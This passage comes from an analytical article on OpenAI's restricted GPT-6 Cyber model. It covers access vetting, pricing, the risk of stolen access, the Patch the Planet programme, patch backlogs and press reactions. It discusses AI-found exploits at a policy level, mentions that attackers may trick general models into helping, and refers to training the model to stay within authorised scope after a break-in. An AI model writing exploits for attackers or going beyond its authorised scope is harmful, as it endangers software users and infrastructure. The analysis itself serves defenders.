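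The privacy makes false alarms harder to recognise, because investigators can't read the requests. Even the full text wouldn't show whether the university had hired the firm. To find out, OpenAI would have to ask for the contract or contact the university.

OpenAI's plan to use data from Blue users caused a separate dispute. In late October, the company began telling members, including those who had opted out of sharing, that it would use sessions on their personal accounts "to improve our models", including to strengthen its safeguards. Some members feared they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, told CyberScoop that users could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

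Matin's explanation is plausible, since a monitor has to be trained on examples of suspicious behaviour. But the original message promised improved models, with safeguards as one example, so researchers understandably read it differently. They also can't check how OpenAI uses the sessions it collects.

### What the model costs

GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much per token as Astra. Astra's price comes from MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Pricing and Access*, and the price of the previous cyber model from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber*:

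| Model | Per million input tokens | Per million output tokens | Cost of the example job |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $50 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | $12.50 | $75 | $40 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $20 | $100 | $60 |

At the basic rates, a job with two million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens costs an extra $30. That is trivial to a firm that bills for days of an expert's time, so price does little to limit who uses the model for small jobs. It matters more in a search like the Linux run, which cost $1.2 million. An attacker with stolen access wouldn't pay at all, although a sudden rise in the victim's bill might reveal the theft.

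### Critical infrastructure and the wider release

When it launched GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI singled out critical infrastructure, meaning services such as electricity, water and hospitals whose failure would quickly endanger the public. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has a new partnership with Dragos, a company that protects operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. Operators often can't patch these computers quickly because they would have to stop the equipment first.

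Many operators also lack money for security. On September 3, the day it released Astra, OpenAI promised $1 billion in support for essential services around the world. The total includes training, technical help and subsidised access to the cyber models and products, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. OpenAI plans to provide the subsidised access over six months. Infrastructure operators, local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply.

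OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* warns that applying guarantees neither funding nor model access. A water company that receives credits would still need Red and then approval for GPT-6 Cyber. The billion dollars is therefore a poor guide to how many infrastructure defenders can use the model.

OpenAI promised to extend access to all Red customers in the weeks after launch, but on November 30 the access rules still required separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed this in the first days of December. The 25-day delay was still consistent with OpenAI's promise, but it meant that by then only some Red customers, already a select group, had gotten the defenders' head start.

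### Anthropic and Google

Anthropic restricts its Mythos models to approved organisations through its Glasswing programme. According to Shao, the programme gives vetted users access to capabilities that Anthropic's public models might block. Google's similar programme, Fairwind, lets vetted defenders use its general model, Gemini 4 Argon, without cyber guardrails. Fairwind is closer to OpenAI's reduced-refusal setting for Astra than to GPT-6 Cyber, which has further training for attack work.

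OpenAI and Anthropic have differed more over data. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic kept business customers' data for 30 days if they used Mythos 5 or its general model, Fable 5. Anthropic later planned to let companies with zero-retention policies store the data on their own servers or with certain cloud providers instead.

Keeping records is the better protection against a customer who misuses the model, because investigators can later read what happened. But the records would also be worth stealing, because they contain information about unfixed flaws. Anthropic's later plan is a sensible compromise if investigators can get the records when they need them and a dishonest customer can't delete them first.

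### The case for a head start

OpenAI argues that defenders have a limited time to prepare before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls this period the "defender's window". For example, if a browser's developers get a strong model three months before criminals do, they can find and fix many of the flaws criminals would have used.

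During safety tests in the spring, the general model GPT-5.5 found a flaw in the part of Firefox that runs WebAssembly. Mozilla fixed it two days before the Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, and five of the six registered Firefox entries withdrew as a result, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). The fix had apparently made months of the entrants' work useless. Nobody successfully attacked Firefox at the contest. The episode is good evidence for searching early, but because OpenAI found the flaw itself, it is little help in deciding how many outside customers should have access.

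How much a head start helps depends on what defenders do with it. It helps most with software like Firefox, which updates itself within days. A server that nobody has patched for a year will still have the flaw when the head start ends.

*Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) supports restricting access because, if anyone could use a model that writes working exploits, misuse would grow faster than maintainers could review code. The restriction also lets OpenAI cut off a customer who misuses the model, which it couldn't do if it had published the model for anyone to download.

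### Stolen and resold access

Criminals could gain access to the model through any approved customer. They could bribe an employee, break into the customer's network, or set up a respectable-looking company and apply themselves. OpenAI bans resale, but a customer that breaks the ban won't tell OpenAI.

The risk grows with the number of customers. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its access, and these chances are independent. With *n* customers, the probability of at least one leak in a year is

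1 − 0.99ⁿ.

If each customer independently had a 1% chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with 20 customers and 87% with 200. The 1% is only an illustration, but at any fixed rate the chance rises with the number of customers. Extending the model to all Red customers would help more defenders but also make a leak more likely.

The controls can lower the rate and limit what a thief gains. The allowlist blocks someone who has only a copied key, but not an intruder who sends requests from inside the firm's network. Monitoring may catch the intruder, but that could take time because a security firm's normal work looks much like an attack.

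Vetting can also fail because of flaws in OpenAI's own software. The company had to fix a technical fault in its identity checks and remove access from the affected individual Blue accounts, whose owners then had to apply again. The fault didn't concern GPT-6 Cyber. It is unclear how many accounts were involved or whether any belonged to people who should have failed the checks.

Even perfect vetting would leave attackers with other options. They might trick Astra into helping, and when Astra doesn't refuse, it is nearly as good as GPT-6 Cyber at writing exploits. They can also use models that no American company controls, such as GLM 5.3. The restrictions on GPT-6 Cyber are worth having because they make attacks harder and slower, but they can't keep these abilities from attackers for long.

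### Open-source projects and Patch the Planet

O'Shei mainly objects that vetting protects companies that can afford demanding compliance contracts, while the open-source projects those companies depend on cannot afford them. Independent maintainers have to deal with other people's automated searches. They will also need protection from attackers once equivalent models are widely available.

A volunteer who maintains a small software library can't apply for Red as an individual. To get Blue, the volunteer needs a paid plan, a hardware key and an identity check, and must live in a region where OpenAI offers Daybreak. Even with Blue, Astra keeps its standard safeguards. If someone with GPT-6 Cyber sent the volunteer fifty exploits, the volunteer would have to assess them with a weaker model.

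OpenAI launched Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits on June 22. The program sends security engineers who already have access to the strongest model to help maintainers, rather than giving every maintainer access. The engineers ask the maintainers what help they want, then search for flaws, reproduce them, remove duplicates and false alarms, and write patches and tests. The maintainers decide which patches to accept and how to handle disclosure.

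The engineers' review is the most useful part of the programme. OpenAI acknowledges that frontier models produce many false positives, so in the initial work Trail of Bits' engineers checked every security issue by hand before submitting it.

The engineers also leave behind tools that a project can keep using. They used GPT-5.5-Cyber to build a fuzzing lab, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs to see which ones make it fail. Building the lab took less than a day, and Trail of Bits estimates that it would have taken at least several weeks by hand.

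The first projects included Python, the Go programming language and cURL, a tool that a great many programs use to transfer data. Participating projects receive ChatGPT Pro accounts, API credits and, under some conditions, OpenAI's code-scanning product, but the offer doesn't include GPT-6 Cyber.

The programme grew quickly between August, when OpenAI published an earlier set of totals, and the start of November:

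| | August | Start of November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects under review | 41 | 65 |
| Issues identified | 858 | 1,885 |
| Patches produced | 263 | 661 |
| Patches accepted by maintainers | 143 | 458 |

The number of issues rose by 1,027, less than the 1,724 vulnerabilities from the Linux kernel run in October, so these totals can't include that whole run. Maintainers had accepted 54% of the patches by August and 69% by November. The patches may have been getting better, or maintainers may only have had more time to review the earlier ones. Either way, maintainers are accepting most of the finished patches, which is more than many automated bug reports achieve.

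Patch the Planet serves the 65 projects it reaches well, but that is a small number when open-source code makes up an estimated 70–90% of modern software. Expanding it is difficult because skilled engineers are much harder to add than API credits. Maintainers can apply to join, but a little-known library with one volunteer may never get the attention of anyone who could help, even if thousands of companies depend on it. OpenAI could reach more of these projects by letting open-source foundations apply for Red on their behalf. The foundations' own security staff would use GPT-6 Cyber and check the results.

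## How the press and security specialists responded

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber during a wave of AI-assisted cyberattacks. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in such attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

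Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is almost eight times the earlier daily rate. AI may have played a part in many of these breaches, but the count covers break-ins of every kind, some of which may have happened well before anyone reported them. On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

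No public evidence links GPT-6 Cyber to any of these attacks. All three trends began before OpenAI released the model on November 5, and only approved customers had it for the rest of the month. If the NCSC is right about good practice, most victims needed to install existing updates and protect their passwords more than they needed anyone to find zero-days.

### What reporters checked

Shao treated the launch mainly as a business story, in which alarm about AI attacks is growing and OpenAI wants a share of what companies spend in response. Riley focused on the model's training to stay within authorized scope after the break-in at Hugging Face. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) led with the counts of Linux exploits and Firefox flaws, while Kovacs led with the Linux count and the cost per flaw. Abdullahi's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*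 (2026) stressed stronger exploits and tighter safeguards, which is close to OpenAI's own description. CyberScoop's headline described OpenAI as "touting better performance", which made clear that the claim was OpenAI's.

Riley made the most useful check, comparing OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks with Irregular's finding, in the system card, that the two models were broadly comparable except on long tasks. Shao repeated OpenAI's claim in Fortune without mentioning Irregular's finding, so readers probably overestimated the new model.

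Bot Mutiny was unusually open about what it hadn't checked. It had read OpenAI's announcement but not the system card or Mozilla's advisory, and it relied on another site, CASRAI, for a summary of The Register's coverage. It warned readers that every figure came from OpenAI's own tests, which was sensible but slightly too broad, because Mozilla rated the severity of the 81 Firefox flaws. The Firefox claim is also the easiest for a reporter to check, since Mozilla's advisories are public.

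Shao's article reports that, according to OpenAI, 588 of the 948 Linux flaws with working exploits were previously unknown, an important figure that most of the coverage left out. The other 360, or 38%, were therefore already known to somebody. This roughly agrees with the report that a third of the flaws were under public discussion, and both figures could be right if some flaws were known only privately. The run therefore exploited at most 588 zero-days, which is still a very large number for one piece of software.

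Neither Shao nor Riley quotes an outside security specialist. Many of the best arguments come from people responding to the large number of flaws found by AI, only some of which GPT-6 Cyber found.

### Finding outpaces fixing

Chris Hughes of Noma Security, an AI security company, pointed out that OpenAI's dashboard for Patch the Planet showed fewer than a quarter of the flaws fixed. The figure supports the most common worry about models like GPT-6 Cyber, that they find flaws much faster than people can repair them.

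A model can search code day and night, and a company that wants more findings can pay for more computing power. A maintainer then has to understand each finding, decide how serious it is, and fix it without breaking anything else. The number of maintainers hasn't grown to match, so reports pile up, and an attacker with a similar model may find the same flaws before they are fixed. More searching can therefore make security worse for a while, especially if somebody steals or leaks the reports.

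Anthropic has run into the same problem. In its first update on Project Glasswing, it described the bottleneck as "the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches". An article reposted on longform.social quotes the company as saying that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. At that point, Anthropic had disclosed 530 high- or critical-severity bugs, and 75 of them (14%) had been patched.

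Hughes's figure is still right on a more recent version of the dashboard, which Trail of Bits publishes without a date. The table compares it with the two earlier sets of totals for the programme, assuming that each patch fixes one issue:

| | August | Start of November | Later dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported | 858 | 1,885 | 2,036 |
| Fixes merged | 143 | 458 | 466 |
| Share with a merged fix | 17% | 24% | 23% |
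| Issues without a merged fix | 715 | 1,427 | 1,570 |

Between August and November, the share of issues with a fix rose by seven percentage points, but the number without one doubled. The second trend matters more here, because attackers care about how many flaws are still open.

But "fewer than a quarter" makes the repair work look worse than it is. The total of 2,036 includes reports that the project closed when it first sorted them, and some of those will never need a fix. Another 213 issues have a patch waiting for a decision. The programme also grew so quickly that more than half of November's issues had arrived since August, which left maintainers little time to deal with them.

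A better measure would follow one batch of reports over time. The published totals don't allow that, but they do put an upper limit on the share fixed. If all 458 fixes merged by November were for the 858 issues reported by August, maintainers would have fixed 53% of them. The true share must be lower, since they surely fixed some newer issues too. So the eventual repair rate could be about twice Hughes's figure, but at least 47% of the August issues still had no merged fix in November.

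The issues also vary widely in importance. Many of those on the dashboard are in Scapy, a tool for examining and creating network traffic, and a typical one lets a malformed message stop the tool from recording. That could help an intruder hide, but it is much less serious than a way to gain root on a Linux server. Some entries are labeled "info", the lowest severity level. The number of serious flaws still open would be more useful than the total.

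### Where the reports pile up

Anthropic publishes more detail than OpenAI about what happens to its findings, so its dashboard shows better where they get stuck. Anthropic (2026) gives these counts as of November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
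| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The stages don't form a simple sequence, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports straight to maintainers and warns that these may contain false positives. Only 12% of the reported findings have a patch, about half the share for Patch the Planet. The two companies choose different projects and count differently, so the difference is weak evidence that OpenAI's programme works better. That is plausible, though, because Trail of Bits' engineers write patches along with their reports.

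The biggest drop comes before any maintainer is involved, because outside firms had reviewed only one candidate in six. Of the 6,009 findings the firms confirmed, only 1,862 had been reported through that route, though some of the rest are duplicates. A shortage of maintainers is therefore only part of the problem, since the people who review the models' output can't keep up either. Hiring more reviewers would send maintainers even more reports.

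The figures at both ends of this table are somewhat unreliable. In November, Anthropic lowered several of its totals after finding that many reports duplicated its other findings. Its patch count includes only patches that landed after it sent the report, according to the dashboard's notes (Anthropic, 2026). VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, checked an earlier version of the records and found 18 flaws that had been patched before Anthropic reported them. OpenAI's count of 948 Linux flaws deserves a similar outside check.

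### From a merged patch to a safe computer

As with the Linux patches, a merged fix doesn't protect people until they install it, and attackers can study it in the meantime. The university's IT office, for example, might delay an update until the end of term to avoid the risk of breaking the backups during exams. The dashboard would already show the flaw as fixed, because neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's figures measure whether fixes are installed.

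The best recent example is a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used to run websites. The security company Calif found it in the summer with GPT-5.6 Sol, as part of Patch the Planet. Another security company, Wiz, independently found the same flaw and a second one. OpenAI describes two months of work with PHP's maintainers and companies such as Cloudflare, which can block attacks on websites whose owners haven't updated yet. The aim was to have the patch and these protections in place before attackers knew what to look for.

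*The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts how the secret PHP flaw became known in October, more than six hours early. Dan Lorenc, whose team was preparing fixed builds of PHP, had heard from one of the original researchers that something was coming. His team found the flaw itself that same night. Lorenc later decided to ship the fixed builds before the agreed time, and he apologised to PHP's maintainers for the extra stress.

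The response took two months to prepare, but rediscovering the flaw took only one night once somebody knew roughly where to look. Lorenc's users got the fix sooner, but everyone else lost several hours of preparation, and anyone who compared the new builds with the old ones could see what had changed. His decision is easier to defend if attackers were already close to finding the flaw, which they may well have been, since at least three teams had found it.

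The head of the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group that security companies use to share information, responded to the PHP flaw by urging faster patching, according to Superpower Daily's *Cyber Threat Alliance chief urges faster patching after AI-assisted PHP flaw discovery*. This is good advice for anyone who runs a website, but operators of critical infrastructure will find it harder to follow.

Others were more alarmed. Joshua Achiam, who used to work at OpenAI, wrote that it "Feels like March 1, 2020 for Cyber", a reference to the last days before the pandemic lockdowns, and wondered whether internet lockdowns would follow within a couple of months. Mowshowitz reports that many people at a small conference expected the internet to become severely hostile within 6 to 12 months. He himself recommends easy, basic precautions just in case, but sees no reason to panic or cancel travel plans. A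 month later, the NCSC reported that ordinary precautions still stopped nearly every attack, which fits his advice better than Achiam's comparison.

### Whether attackers will run out of flaws

If models can find flaws in bulk, defenders might eventually fix so many that attackers struggle to find any. O'Shei, a developer who teaches at Université Paris 8, hopes for something similar. He writes that automated checks could clear backlogs of known kinds of bug.

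This hope depends on how often different people find the same flaws. If a program contained a million flaws and each search found a random hundred, fixing those hundred would make almost no difference to an attacker, who would find a different hundred. But if most searches find the same flaws, each repair probably removes one an attacker would have found. The evidence favours substantial overlap between searches. At least three teams found the PHP flaw, VulnCheck describes several researchers reporting the same vulnerability, and more than a third of the Linux flaws OpenAI exploited were already known.

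However, better models can also find flaws that earlier models could not. Most of the additional Linux flaws that GPT-6 Cyber exploited in October probably existed when GPT-5.6 Sol searched in July but were beyond Sol's abilities. Fixing every flaw that today's models can find would still protect against attackers who have only those models, but the work would have to start again with the next generation. Programmers also keep introducing new flaws as they write new code.

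Partial repair helps less than it seems to, because one open flaw may be enough for an attacker. Suppose an attacker's model finds ten flaws in a program, each of which would be enough to break in, and defenders have already fixed a share *f* of all the flaws such a model can find. If the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten still works is

1 − *f*¹⁰.

With 90% of the flaws fixed, that chance is still 65%, and with 99% fixed, it drops to about 10%. Most of the benefit therefore comes when defenders have fixed nearly all the flaws. Repairs help sooner for a browser, because an attacker usually needs two different kinds of flaw and defenders can block the attack by eliminating either kind.

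Mozilla, with its paid engineers, could plausibly reach that point with Firefox, but a small software library maintained by one volunteer is unlikely to. Someone could test the hope by running the same model, with the same budget, on successive versions of a program. If the number of new flaws fell steadily, defenders would be winning.

### The unimpressed

When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, some security experts argued that many AI-found flaws were neither new nor easy to exploit, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). This objection was reasonable then, and it still applies to some of the minor bugs on the Patch the Planet dashboard, but it no longer applies to the Linux kernel flaws. All 948 of them have an exploit that gives root access, and 588 were new.

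O'Shei makes nearly the opposite mistake when he writes that finding a flaw "requires the exact same reasoning as writing an exploit for it". If so, GPT-6 Cyber should have been able to exploit nearly every flaw it found, but it got root from only 55% of the kernel flaws it reproduced. The two skills overlap a lot, which is why the model is dangerous, but exploitation is a separate and often harder step.

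One could also see the release as mostly marketing, since OpenAI was already trying to sell its security products to businesses. Irregular's results support this view, because they suggest that a customer who already has Astra with reduced refusals gains only a little from the release.

Even if OpenAI had commercial reasons for finding 948 ways to take over a Linux machine, the findings can still be real, and the maintainers have the same work to do.

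### Whether to slow down

Many of these disagreements are about facts and could be settled with better data, but the dispute over how quickly a company should report the flaws its models find is not one of them. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down want time to design good patches. VulnCheck argues for reporting relatively quickly because other people will find flaws that sit in a queue, and it points to the 18 that were fixed before Anthropic reported them. Linux's developers have gone furthest, treating AI-found flaws as public from the start.

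Both sides accept that there are too many findings for the people available. They disagree about whether an overworked volunteer is safer knowing about a flaw they have no time to fix. Knowing about a serious flaw probably does help, since the volunteer can at least drop other work or warn users, but a hundred minor reports may only bury the serious one. Anthropic currently takes a similar approach, deciding when to contact maintainers based on how severe the findings are and how many reports the maintainers already have.
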